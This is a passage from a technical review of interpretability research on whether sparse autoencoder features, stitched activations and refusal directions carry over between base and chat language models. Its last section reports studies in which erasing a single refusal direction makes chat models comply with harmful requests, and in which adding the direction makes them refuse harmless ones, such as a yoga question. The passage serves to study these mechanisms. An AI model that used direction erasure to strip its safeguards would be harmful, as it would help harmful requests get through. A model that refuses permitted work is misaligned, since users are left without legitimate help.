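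The researchers also tested the SAEs on chat responses. They took about 50 instructions from a public set, had Mistral's chat model answer them, and applied the SAEs only to the answers' tokens. The loss rose from 0.16 to 0.46 with the chat SAE and to 0.49 with the base SAE. The chat SAE left 46% of the variance in the chat model's activations unexplained, and the base SAE left 50%. The gap between the two SAEs narrowed mainly because the chat SAE, which was also trained on web text, did worse on these answers.

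### Very long activations

The researchers excluded less than 0.25% of tokens in every model. For Mistral, the cutoff was about three times the average activation length. More than half of the excluded Mistral tokens were the special token that marks the start of a text, and most of the others were newlines. In Qwen1.5's chat model, all the excluded tokens were within the first ten positions.

Each SAE could reconstruct these activations in the model it was trained on, but not in the other. When the researchers put the tokens back, the base SAE's average squared error on Mistral's chat model rose from 1,327 to 724,350, and its unexplained variance rose from 39% to 68%. These tokens, about 0.2% of the total, therefore accounted for more than 99% of the squared error. For Qwen1.5, unexplained variance rose from 41% to 260%.

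This does not necessarily mean that the models represent these tokens differently in any interesting way. If an activation is ten times the usual length and changes by 10%, the change is as long as an ordinary activation. For the same reason, averaging activation differences over a whole text may mostly measure the change at the start token, so it is sensible to drop such positions first. Chat templates add more of these positions. Lieberum and colleagues found that the tokens that open the user's turn in Gemma's template also have unusually long activations, and left them out when they trained SAEs on the chat model.

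### When transfer fails outright

Even without the high-norm activations, SAEs transferred poorly between the base and chat versions of the first-generation Gemma 2B. On web text, the base SAE raised the chat model's loss from 3.13 to 10.12, and its squared error was 16 times the variance of the activations. The chat SAE did even worse on the base model. It activated 6,928 latents per token, about a fifth of its dictionary, and raised the loss to 98.3, whereas replacing the activations with zeros raised it to only 12.45.

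The researchers traced the failure to the weights, which changed much more in this pair than in others. This is only a loose explanation, because a large weight change could rotate the basis, shift the average activation, rescale the activations, or do all three. Fitting a linear map between the two models would help separate these effects and would show whether the features survived in new coordinates.

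Another team tested models fine-tuned for a task rather than for conversation. They applied existing base-model SAEs for Mistral-7B and the first-generation Gemma 2B to a Mistral fine-tuned on mathematics and a Gemma fine-tuned on Python code. The Gemma model had started from the chat version, so it was two rounds of fine-tuning away from the base model. For Mistral, the SAE raised the loss by 0.15 in the base model and 0.16 in the tuned one, while unexplained variance rose from 32% to 42%. For Gemma, the increase in loss went from 0.51 to 4.21, and the squared error grew to 11 times the variance.

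Before running the SAEs, the team computed the average cosine similarity between the base and chat models' activations on the same text, which was 0.96 for the Mistral pair and 0.67 for the Gemma pair. This check takes very little compute and correctly predicted which SAE would transfer, although two pairs are weak evidence.

The team then sampled up to 1,000 latents from each SAE and correlated each latent's activations in the base and tuned models over the same tokens. The average correlation was 0.96 for Mistral and 0.39 for Gemma. About 10% of the Gemma latents had a correlation above 0.8, so a few features may have transferred even though the SAE as a whole did not.

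This correlation is more relevant to subtraction than total reconstruction error is, but it tests only whether the encoder still responds to the same text. If a feature rotated by 20 degrees and nothing else changed, the old latent would read it at 94% of its former strength on every token. The correlation would be 1, even though the decoder vector would now be 20 degrees off.

### Repairing a base SAE

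The 2024 researchers found that a base SAE that handles long activations badly is cheap to repair. They continued training the Mistral base SAE on the chat model's activations for 5 million tokens, compared with 800 million for the original training. This time they left the long activations in:

| SAE applied to Mistral's chat model | Active latents per token (L0) | Loss with SAE | Unexplained variance |
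|---|---|---|---|
| Base SAE, unchanged | 170 | 1.84 | 67.8% |
| Base SAE after 5 million more tokens | 86 | 1.81 | 34.6% |
| Chat SAE trained from scratch | 101 | 1.78 | 30.6% |

With 2.5 million tokens, the Qwen1.5 SAE's unexplained variance fell from 260% to 26%, close to the 24% of a chat SAE trained from scratch.

If less than 1% of the original training is enough to fix a dictionary, most of the dictionary was probably close to right already. How close is uncertain, because the reconstruction scores would improve whether the extra training taught the SAE a handful of very long vectors and left the rest unchanged, or turned thousands of decoder vectors slightly. Comparing the decoder vectors before and after the repair would distinguish the two, but the researchers reported only reconstruction scores. They also noted that they had not checked whether the repaired latents were as interpretable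 as those of a new SAE.

### Other models, and the last layer

Later tests mostly gave similar results. Lieberum and colleagues trained several SAEs directly on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using pretraining documents wrapped in its chat template. They then compared these with the base SAEs on 1,024 responses written by the chat model. The base SAEs raised the loss by almost as little as the chat SAEs did but did worse on unexplained variance, as had happened with Mistral.

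They suggested that post-training re-weights old features and also adds some chat-specific ones that have little effect on predicting the next token. The base SAE would miss the chat-specific features, so it would explain less of the variance without hurting the loss. This is plausible but speculative, as they acknowledged. Small rotations of old features could produce the same pattern if the resulting errors have little effect on later layers.

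*Llama Scope* (2024) took SAEs trained on the base model Llama-3.1-8B, in two sizes at each of its 32 layers, and tested them on conversations run through the chat version. Only the last-layer SAEs did noticeably worse than on the base model. At layer 15, the larger SAE raised the loss by 0.162 in the base model and 0.090 in the chat model. *Llama Scope* warns against concluding that the SAE fits the chat model better, because predicting chat text may be less sensitive to errors.

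The base SAE also does worse at the last layer in Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens over many steps instead of writing from left to right. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared a base SAE with one trained on the instruction-tuned model, testing both on the tuned model. They did almost equally well at five layers spread through most of the network, but at the sixth, the deepest, the base SAE raised the loss much more.

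These failures are consistent with Wang's result from averaging the weights of Llama-3.2-1B and its chat version, where the last layer also caused the problems. The last layers feed almost directly into the choice of the next token, which post-training is meant to change. A base dictionary or a subtraction is therefore safest in the middle of the network.

Many researchers now assume that features transfer. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) applies the Gemma 2 9B base SAEs directly to the chat model and cites the earlier results as justification. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of the base model of GPT-4o, a commercial model, then used it to interpret post-trained versions of the model on chat conversations. This is good evidence that transferred SAEs are useful beyond the small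 open models, but finding useful latents is a weaker test than measuring how well the whole dictionary fits.

### Six models at three depths

The 2024 experiments changed the model but usually kept the text fixed, so they could not measure how much of the damage comes from conversation being a new kind of text. Galichin and colleagues separated the effects of changing the model and changing the text. They used the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, and the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5. For each, they trained TopK SAEs on the base model at three layers, roughly 35%, 55% and 75% of the way through the network. Each SAE had 65,536 latents, 100 of them active per token, and was trained on 2 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a cleaned web-text collection.

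Each SAE was run on the base model with web text, on the base model with real user conversations, and on the chat model with the same conversations. Moving from web text to conversations raised unexplained variance by about 5 percentage points, and moving from the base model to the chat model added another 2 to 3. A chat SAE, trained on the chat model with conversations, did about 9 points better than the transferred base SAE, despite training on only a quarter as many tokens.

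So most of the loss in quality came from the text. The base SAE was trained on web pages, and it described conversations less well even in the base model. That is encouraging for a shared basis, since it leaves only 2 to 3 points for changes to the activations from post-training. The loss from changing the model had been larger in the Mistral and Qwen1.5 experiments. With the text held fixed, unexplained variance rose by 7 points for Mistral and 15 for Qwen1.5. Those experiments used a different kind of SAE, different models and web text, and any of these could explain the difference.

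Qwen2.5 was an exception, with little degradation in any setting. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the conversations in its pretraining data. That is a good explanation for the step from web text to conversations, because the model is the same in both. The SAE may have transferred well from the base to the chat model because post-training changed the model little. According to Wang's measurements, post-training moved the weights of these two Qwen2.5 models much less than those of the Gemma 2 2B and Llama models in the same group.

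### The feature-drift argument

The 2024 researchers thought that features transfer from the base model to the chat model because the two models' activations are very similar. Galichin and colleagues instead proposed feature drift, in which the directions stay the same and post-training changes which of them are active and how strongly.

They first looked for tokens whose base and chat activations are not similar. They ran 10 million tokens of web text through both models, rescaled the activations to remove differences in overall length, and kept the tokens where the cosine between the two activations was below 0.9 (an angle of more than 26 degrees). The median share of such tokens across the six models was 13.0% in the early layer, 17.1% in the middle layer and 12.7% in the late layer. Activation similarity therefore can't fully explain transfer, but it may well explain most of it, because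 the other 83 to 87% of tokens had a cosine of at least 0.9.

On the divergent tokens they computed two ratios. The explained ratio compares the SAE's error on the chat activation with the activation difference:

$$\text{explained ratio} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x^{\text{chat}} - \hat{x}^{\text{chat}}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x^{\text{chat}} - x^{\text{base}}\|^2}.$$

If the SAE captured everything the models share and nothing that distinguishes them, its reconstruction would equal the base activation, and the ratio would be 1. A ratio below 1 means that the base dictionary can express at least part of the difference between the chat and base activations. The measured ratios were between 0.3 and 0.7.

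The intersection ratio compares the sets of latents that are active in the two models on the same token:

$$\text{intersection ratio} = \frac{|f^{\text{base}} \cap f^{\text{chat}}|}{|f^{\text{base}} \cup f^{\text{chat}}|}.$$

The Jaccard similarity between the sets of latents active in the two models is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. The measured values were between 0.1 and 0.5. Since the SAE keeps 100 latents per token, 0.1 means that about 18 latents were active in both models, and 0.5 means about 67.

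The argument is that the base dictionary reconstructs the chat model's activations well, so its directions are still sufficient, but that it uses different latents on divergent tokens. Post-training must therefore have changed which features are active on a given text, without needing new directions. Galichin and colleagues support this with a case study of refusal, in which latents from the base model's dictionary affected whether the chat model refuses.

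### Three problems with the inference

A low intersection ratio could also mean that the SAE describes these tokens badly and picks latents almost at random. Galichin and colleagues reject this explanation because the loss in reconstruction quality is small. But they measured that quality on all tokens of the conversations, whereas they computed the ratios on the most divergent tokens of web text. An average over all tokens can hide poor reconstruction on a minority of them. For example, an SAE that misses 20% of the variance on 85% of tokens and 53% on the other 15% misses about 25% on average.

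The explained ratio does address the divergent tokens directly, but selecting those tokens also makes a low ratio easier to get. Two activations of length 1 have a squared difference of 0.2 if their cosine is 0.9, and 0.6 if it is 0.7. An SAE that always misses 20% of the squared length would have an explained ratio of 1 on the first pair and 0.33 on the second. The second ratio is lower only because the denominator, the squared difference between the activations, is larger, and the filter keeps the tokens where this difference is large. Ratios of 0.3 to 0.7 are about what an SAE of ordinary quality would produce on such tokens.

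The most serious problem is that rotation can look exactly like drift. In the earlier French example, a 20-degree turn took the activation from $(10, 0)$ to $(9.40, 3.42)$. A base dictionary with a "French" latent along the first axis and a "formal tone" latent along the second reconstructs the turned activation perfectly, so the explained ratio is 0, the best possible value. One latent is active in the base model and two in the chat model, so the intersection ratio is 0.5. Both ratios would count as evidence for feature drift, although the activation only rotated.

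The same problem affects any study that uses a fixed dictionary to analyze fine-tuning. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) fine-tunes the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and tracks the latents of a frozen SAE. It argues that any change in the latents must come from a change in the model's representations, because the SAE did not change. This is correct, but it does not tell us whether a feature became stronger or its direction moved.

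### Can a dictionary rebuild directions that it does not contain?

The French example works because the dictionary happened to have a latent along the second axis. Real dictionaries have tens of thousands of vectors in a space of a few thousand dimensions, so several nearly always point partly in any given direction. How well can they approximate a direction that is not in the dictionary?

The best evidence on this comes from later work by some of the same researchers. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with random, frozen decoder vectors, so that only the encoder learned. With 73,728 latents, 160 of them active per token, these SAEs left 57% of the variance unexplained, against 15% for a fully trained SAE. Drawing the random vectors to match the overall shape of the activations reduced the 57% to 43%. A third version, in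 which training could adjust each decoder vector but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, left only 21.5% unexplained.

They calculate that the chance of any vector in this third dictionary lining up with a given feature is less than one in $10^{300}$. The SAE must therefore have reconstructed most of each activation from vectors that don't represent the model's features. A language model also judged its latents to be nearly as interpretable as those of the fully trained SAE, so a sensible description of a latent doesn't guarantee that its direction is right.

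In another experiment they made artificial activations out of 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE they tried explained about 71% of the variance. TopK, the type used in the feature-drift study, recovered 43% of the true features, and the other three recovered 7 to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. Base SAEs may therefore miss features that matter in a chat model, such as one for declining a request politely, because these are likely to be rare in the web text that base SAEs learn from.

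A dictionary is also only one of many possible lists of a model's features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both, and TopK SAEs depended more on the starting weights than SAEs with an L1 penalty. If two dictionaries for the same model differ this much, finding that one of them also fits the chat model does not identify which features the two models share.

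The text used to train an SAE also matters. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* reports that SAEs trained on a small Qwen chat model with web text could not reconstruct its refusal direction from a few latents, while an SAE trained on the same model with conversations did better.

These results make transfer weaker evidence that the two models have identical features, but it is still some evidence. The SAEs with random vectors had encoders trained on the activations they had to reconstruct. A transferred SAE has no such training, yet it does nearly as well as an SAE trained on the chat model. It could not do this if post-training had scrambled the basis.

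A rough calculation shows how much change could still go unnoticed. Suppose post-training rotated every activation by an angle $\theta$, into directions that the base dictionary can't express. The unexplained variance would rise by about $\sin^2\theta$, so the 2 to 3 points that Galichin and colleagues measured would correspond to a rotation of 8 to 10 degrees. The difference between the two models' activations would then be 14 to 17% as long as the activation itself. The rotation could be larger if the dictionary can partly approximate the new directions.

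New features can go unnoticed in the same way. A feature with a strength of 4, in an activation of length 30, accounts for $16/900$, or 1.8%, of the squared length. Even if the base SAE missed this feature entirely, the unexplained variance on the tokens where it is active would rise by less than 2 percentage points.

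## What does inserting one model's activations into the other show?

The reconstruction score of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) counts every part of an activation that the SAE rebuilds, including parts the language model never uses. Another kind of test uses a second language model instead of an SAE. Researchers run a text through one model up to some layer, pass the activations to the other model, and run its remaining layers on them. Those layers can use a concept only if the first model represents it in a direction that affects their computation.

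### Joining two networks

The technique comes from computer vision. In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) cut image-recognition networks in two and joined the first part of one to the last part of another with a small trainable linear layer, called the stitch, keeping both parts frozen. The receiving network, AlexNet, mislabelled 43% of test images on its own. The error was 46% when its first two convolutional layers were replaced by those of another network trained on the same images, and 50% when the first five were. With five layers from a network trained to recognise places, it was 65%. When Lenc and Vedaldi passed the activations on unchanged, the error was over 99%. The networks had learned much of the same information but stored it in different coordinates.

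Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, made this into a measurement. If $A_{\le\ell}$ is the first $\ell$ layers of the sending network and $B_{>\ell}$ the later layers of the receiving one, the stitching penalty is

$$\min_{s \in S}\; L\big(B_{>\ell} \circ s \circ A_{\le \ell}\big) - L(B),$$

where $L$ is the loss and $S$ is a family of simple maps, such as linear ones. A penalty of zero means that the receiver does as well with the sender's activations as with its own.

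The map has to be simple because a powerful one could learn the task on its own. A linear map can rotate, stretch or discard directions, but it can't do the nonlinear processing needed to recognise a concept. If a linear map is enough, the sending network has presumably done that processing already. To check this, Bansal and colleagues stitched an untrained network into a trained one, and performance dropped sharply, especially at later layers. Trained image networks with different random starting points could be joined at every layer with almost no loss in performance. Activations from a network trained on 25,000 images even improved the performance of one trained on 10,000.

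### Stitching language models of different sizes

The maps that Chen and colleagues fitted between language models of different sizes are stitches of this kind. They trained them in pairs, one from the smaller model's residual stream up to the larger model's and one back down:

$$T_\uparrow(h) = hP_\uparrow + b_\uparrow, \qquad T_\downarrow(h) = hP_\downarrow + b_\downarrow.$$

Training minimised the squared error between mapped and real activations, plus a penalty when mapping an activation to the other model and back did not recover the original. It did not use the next-token loss, so that loss is a fair test of the maps. With GPT-2 small's activations inserted, GPT-2 medium predicted text only about as well as GPT-2 small does alone, so the extra capacity of the larger model's later layers did not improve its predictions. The stitched Gemma 2 model did worse than either model alone.

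The maps can also transfer an SAE from the small model to the large one. One map takes a large-model activation down to the small model's space, the small model's SAE reconstructs it, and the other map takes the reconstruction back up. Because the maps are affine, these steps are equivalent to a single new SAE for the large model, in which each old decoder vector $d$ becomes $dP_\uparrow$. Unexplained variance rose from 17% on Pythia-70M to 52% on Pythia-160M, from 11% to 39% for the GPT-2 pair, and from 21% to 42% for Gemma 2. Part of this increase is unavoidable, because the transferred decoder vectors span no more dimensions than the small model has.

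The transferred SAE is a good starting point for further training. On Pythia-160M, training from it reached about 90% explained variance with 30 to 50% less compute than training an SAE from scratch. Fitting the stitch took about 1% of the compute of a full SAE training run. The saving assumes that the small model's SAE already exists.

Single directions transferred unevenly. A probe trained on Pythia-70M was about as accurate on mapped Pythia-160M activations as a probe trained on Pythia-160M directly. Chen and colleagues also transferred steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Each vector was the mean activation on text in another language minus the mean on English text, and it pushed the model to answer in that language. The 2B Gemma model answered in German 81% of the time with its own German vector and 79% of the time with one mapped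 from the 9B model. For Hungarian, the rates were 72% and 6%. Vectors for languages that are common in web text transferred better.

To see which features transfer, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping their structure but changing their content. They called a latent structural if it was active on every version (such as one for the last comma in a list) and semantic if it was active on only some (such as one for food). Structural latents transferred fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer either well or badly. One explanation is that larger models use their extra dimensions mainly for more specific concepts.

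Instruction-following vectors transferred weakly between the chat versions of the two Gemma models. Chen and colleagues suspect the chat template is the cause. They computed these vectors at the last token of the prompt, after several template tokens, but had fitted the stitch on web text, which has none. A fitted map can be trusted only on the kind of text used to fit it, and much of the effect of post-training appears on chat-formatted text.

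### Why subtraction needs the identity stitch

A learned linear stitch between a model and a randomly rotated copy of it would undo the rotation and have no penalty, even though subtracting one model's activations from the other's would not be meaningful. The identity stitch, which passes activations on unchanged, is therefore the relevant test for subtraction. Bansal and colleagues rejected it as too naive for comparing networks because it fails even when two networks differ only in the order of their neurons. That sensitivity is useful for a base and chat pair, since reordering the neurons would also make subtraction meaningless.

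An identity stitch needs no training. Applied at every token, it is equivalent to running one model's early layers followed by the other's late layers. *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026) built hybrids from two models fine-tuned separately from one base, one to reason in English and the other in another language. Replacing the second model's middle layers with the English model's materially improved its accuracy, while replacing only early layers transferred little reasoning ability. The transplanted middle layers had to process the second model's activations and produce outputs that its later layers could use, which would be hard if fine-tuning had given the two models very different representational bases.

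### From a tuned model into its base

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced cross-model activation patching, which runs the same input through two models and replaces chosen activations in one with those from the other. The paper studied entity tracking, in which the model reads what each of seven boxes contains, such as the apple in box F and the computer in box Q, and then completes "Box F contains the". Llama-7B was right 66% of the time, while two versions tuned only on arithmetic, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, reached 82%.

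Prakash and colleagues found 72 attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) that reproduced Llama-7B's full accuracy with all other heads switched off. The same heads reached 73% accuracy in Goat-7B and 72% in FLoat-7B, so tuning had kept most of the mechanism. Some of these heads work out the position of the right object in the list, others pass that position on, and the last group uses it to fetch the object.

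Prakash and colleagues then inserted the outputs of attention heads from the tuned models into Llama-7B without transforming them. Inserting the outputs of the heads that fetch the object raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the tuned models. Inserting the outputs of the heads that pass on the position also helped substantially. They found this compatibility interesting because the tuned models could have used "completely different subspaces".

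The result for the position heads is arguably better evidence of a shared basis than the result for the fetching heads. The fetching heads write something close to the answer, and tuning is probably least likely to change directions that stand for output words, since the model's final layer has to turn them into tokens. No comparable constraint applies to a direction for "third item in the list". However, the experiment covers only one task, and the activations came from models tuned on arithmetic. The study's conversational model, Vicuna-7B, was only one point more accurate than Llama-7B, so there was almost no gain to trace.

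*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) gives more direct evidence about subtracting one model's activations from the other's. The experimenters found the directions in which a tuned model's activations differed most from the base model's, and replaced only the base activation's coordinates along those directions with the tuned model's values. Accuracy rose from 36.3% to 73.0%, and 16 directions were enough to recover 91 to 94% of the tuned model's performance. The base model's later layers could therefore use the information in the difference. Replacing only the coordinates in certain planes that the experimenters had expected to matter raised accuracy by one point.

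Laubrock swapped activations in both directions between the base version of OLMo 2 and a version after supervised fine-tuning, without first mapping them from one model to the other. On prompts containing textbook summaries, the outcome he measured was −0.12 in the base model and −0.50 in the tuned one. Swapping activations at the summary's tokens made little difference at any layer he tested. Swapping them at the tokens after the summary, at layer 14, moved the base model to −0.59 and the tuned model to −0.02, so each model took on roughly the other's behaviour.

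### Factual knowledge transfers better in one direction

Du, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test on chat models in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, along with an instruction-tuned version of each and a version trained only with supervised fine-tuning. Their patching experiments concerned factual knowledge, and they separately compared refusal and truthfulness directions.

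The method uses pairs of statements that differ only in their subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". Du and colleagues ran the true statement and recorded every activation. Then they ran the false statement, replaced a single activation with the recorded one, and measured

$$\log \frac{P(\text{TRUE})}{P(\text{FALSE})}$$

for the model's verdict. If the ratio rises sharply, the replaced activation carried knowledge that the verdict depends on. Repeating this for every layer and token gives a map of where the knowledge sits.

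Within each model, the important activations were at the subject, the object and the last token. The base and instruction-tuned models' maps of important layers and tokens had a correlation of at least 0.98 on all seven datasets. Du and colleagues set the lower half of each map's range to zero before comparing, so the correlation ignores differences among low values. It also can't show whether a feature's direction changed, since a rotated feature would still be at the same layer and token.

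Du and colleagues therefore patched activations between models, again without a map. Base activations inserted into a post-trained model almost always raised the ratio as expected, but activations from a post-trained model often failed to raise it in the base model. They conclude that the base model's knowledge representations still work after post-training, and that post-training also develops new ones.

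### What the asymmetry implies

If post-training had left every relevant direction and its strength unchanged, patching would work equally well from base to chat and from chat to base. Success in only one of these cases is not enough to justify subtracting one model's activations from the other's.

Suppose the base model represents "this statement is true" along $(1,0)$, and its later layers read along $(1,0)$. Post-training moves the feature to $(0,1)$, and the chat model's later layers learn to read along $(1,1)$, so they respond to both the old direction and the new one. For a true statement of strength 4, the activations are:

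| Activation | Chat model's later layers read | Base model's later layers read |
|---|---|---|
| From the base model, $(4,0)$ | 4 | 4 |
| From the chat model, $(0,4)$ | 4 | 0 |

Du and colleagues found this pattern. The activation difference is $(-4,4)$, which looks as if one feature disappeared and another appeared, although both models represent the same fact with the same strength.

Patching can fail even if the chat model only added a new feature and left the old one in place, because each layer rescales an activation before reading it. Without rescaling, the base model would still read 4 from an activation of $(4,4)$, and patching would work. With rescaling, the original activation $(4,0)$ becomes $(1,0)$, and the base model reads 1. If the new feature has strength 12, $(4,12)$ becomes about $(0.32, 0.95)$, and the base model reads 0.32 instead. Real activations have many other components,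 so the effect would be weaker, but a large enough addition can still make patching fail. Failures are therefore evidence of some change, but by themselves they can't show whether an old direction moved or a new feature was added.

The results of Du and colleagues also seem to conflict with those of Prakash and colleagues and of Laubrock, who successfully inserted tuned activations into base models. The type of training can't fully explain the difference, because Laubrock's tuned model had also been through supervised fine-tuning, as had one version of each model in the Du experiments. The number of activations replaced at once may matter. Du and colleagues replaced one at a time, so the inserted activation had to work with the base model's own activations at all the other tokens. Prakash and colleagues replaced the outputs of whole groups of heads, and Laubrock replaced activations at many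 tokens together.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) passed activations between a model that had finished supervised fine-tuning and the same model after all its training, to test whether each one's later layers needed its own earlier layers to carry digits in arithmetic. It found no clear sign of this, but the test was inconclusive because it used only 15 pairs of problems and had wide error margins.

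### What a successful stitch can hide

A stitch measures only what the later layers use. Let $L(x)$ be the chat model's loss when its later layers continue from activation $x$. Since $x^{\text{base}} = x^{\text{chat}} - \Delta$, for small differences

$$L(x^{\text{base}}) - L(x^{\text{chat}}) \approx -\,g^\top \Delta,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss at $x^{\text{chat}}$. Any part of $\Delta$ perpendicular to $g$ drops out. If the chat activation is $(3,5)$, the base activation is $(3,0)$, and the later layers read only the first coordinate, the identity stitch is perfect. Subtraction returns $(0,5)$, which is longer than the part that matters. Bansal and colleagues count this blindness as an advantage of stitching, because adding a thousand useless random coordinates to a network's activations should not make it count as a different network. Subtraction has no such filter.

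Learned stitches can mislead more seriously. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, trained one network to recognise background colours in images without digits, and stitched it into a network that recognised handwritten digits. The hybrid sorted the colours into ten classes with 100% accuracy, compared with 99.0% for the digit network on its own task. Stitching also worked with clusters of random noise, because the stitch only had to map each of ten clusters to a region that the digit network associated with one of the ten digits. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* attributes the problem to ordinary stitching ignoring which input changes each model is insensitive to, and proposes a stricter version. An identity stitch has nothing to train, so it can't learn such a mapping.

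Its failures can still mislead. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) warns that patching can push a model into states it never reaches normally, or open pathways that are usually dormant. It also describes a more careful comparison for asking whether post-training's changes to the late layers depend on its changes to the early ones. Write $S(\text{early}, \text{late})$ for a hybrid's score on some behaviour, and compute

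$$\big[S(\text{chat},\text{chat}) - S(\text{chat},\text{base})\big] - \big[S(\text{base},\text{chat}) - S(\text{base},\text{base})\big].$$

If the result is zero, swapping in the chat model's late layers has the same effect whichever model produced the early activations. If it is large, the chat model's late layers rely on something that post-training changed earlier in the network.

The choice of score also matters, because average next-token loss can hide a failure on the few tokens where post-training changed the model most. This is one reason Minder and colleagues judge their base-and-chat hybrids by how far the output probabilities differ from the chat model's. Small rotations are harder to detect with any score. If the French feature had rotated by 20 degrees, the chat model's later layers would still respond to the base activation at nearly full strength, so the next token would probably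 be the same, although subtraction would leave a large remainder.

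## Was refusal already represented in the base model?

Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, so refusal is a likely example of something the base model lacks. The refusal part of an activation difference would be a new feature if post-training created refusal from nothing, or an old feature that post-training had strengthened if the base model already represented refusal. Early experiments suggested that the feature was old and later ones that post-training had changed it, but these results are compatible.

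### One direction in chat models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed a single refusal direction as the difference between its mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. When they erased that direction from the activations, the models largely stopped refusing. The refusal rate of Llama-3 8B's chat version on harmful requests fell from 95% to 1%. When they added the direction, the models refused harmless requests. Asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

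The models' scores on general benchmarks fell by less than 1% on average, except on a truthfulness test whose questions touch on stereotypes and conspiracy theories.

A direction can control refusal without representing it. Harmful and harmless requests differ both in the features the model detects and in whether it refuses, and a difference in means mixes the two. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their directions could represent "harm" or "danger" instead.

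They also ran harmful and harmless instructions through the base and chat versions of four models and took the cosine between each activation and the chat model's refusal direction. In both versions, the cosine was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones. They concluded that the refusal direction already exists in the base model and that safety training repurposes it.

This is good evidence that base models represent whether a request is harmful, along a direction at least related to the chat model's. It is weaker evidence that the two directions are identical. If post-training had rotated the harm direction by 40 degrees, the base model's harm signal would still have 77% of its strength when projected onto the chat direction, enough to separate harmful from harmless instructions clearly.

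### Several directions, one behaviour

Later work complicated the single-direction account. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in the chat versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The categories included hate speech, help with crimes, incomplete questions, requests that treat the model as a person, and harmless requests that sound harmful. The cosine similarity between the directions for hate speech and crime was 0.92, but between a general safety direction and the one for incomplete questions it was only 0.13.

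Adding any of these directions nevertheless had much the same effect. The model refused more harmful requests and, correspondingly, more harmless ones. The style of refusal varied. The direction for incomplete questions produced terse expressions of confusion, and the one for requests that treat the model as a person made it stress that it was not human. A possible explanation is that the different kinds of refusal shared a small core of SAE latents and added many specialised ones.

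If two directions with a cosine of 0.13 can both make a model refuse, successfully steering a base model with a chat model's direction does not show that the two models represent refusal in the same way, though a failure to steer would be more informative.

*HARC* (2026) separates harmfulness from refusal, building on earlier work that measured a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's instruction and a refusal direction at the template tokens that follow. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions diverge most in the late layers, and the general pattern appears in five model families. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful without that determining whether it refuses.

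A single direction controls refusal less completely in models that reason before they answer. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) found that erasing refusal directions from four open reasoning models made them comply more often, but this worked less reliably than in ordinary chat models and noticeably damaged the reasoning models' general abilities. The written reasoning also influenced the outcome, since the decision to refuse or comply varied much less when the experimenters fixed the reasoning trace.

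### Base models that refuse

Arditi and colleagues assumed that base models do not refuse harmful requests. The researchers who ran the first SAE transfer test checked this assumption in 2024 on the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. They gave each model 100 harmful instructions and counted answers that began with a stock refusal phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". The base models refused 48% of requests on average, and their chat versions refused 90%.

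The prompt had to make a base model behave somewhat like an assistant. Qwen's base model did so with the chat template. Gemma's mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense, so the researchers altered the template slightly. For LLaMA 1, they left out the chat model's usual introduction describing a helpful and polite assistant, because that text might itself have led the base model to refuse.

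They then computed a refusal direction in each base model and another in its chat version, and added each one to the base model's activations. With either direction, the base models refused more than 88% of the harmful requests, but they also refused harmless ones. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, erasing the refusal direction almost eliminated the base model's refusals, as it had in chat models. The researchers concluded that in these two pairs, chat training had reinforced a mechanism the base models already had.

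The results for LLaMA 1 7B were less clear. The base model refused about half of the requests, but bluntly, whereas its chat version, Vicuna 7B, gave long moral explanations. Adding the base model's direction often produced what the researchers called an incompetent refusal, in which the model says it does not understand or cannot help. Erasing a direction did not stop the base model from refusing. Erasing the chat direction stopped Vicuna from refusing, but erasing the base direction did not.

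In Joad and colleagues' models, the general safety direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.30 with the direction for requests beyond the model's abilities. This suggests that if LLaMA 1 mostly refuses by claiming that it cannot do something, its refusal direction may represent inability more than harm. Nobody has tested this on LLaMA 1.

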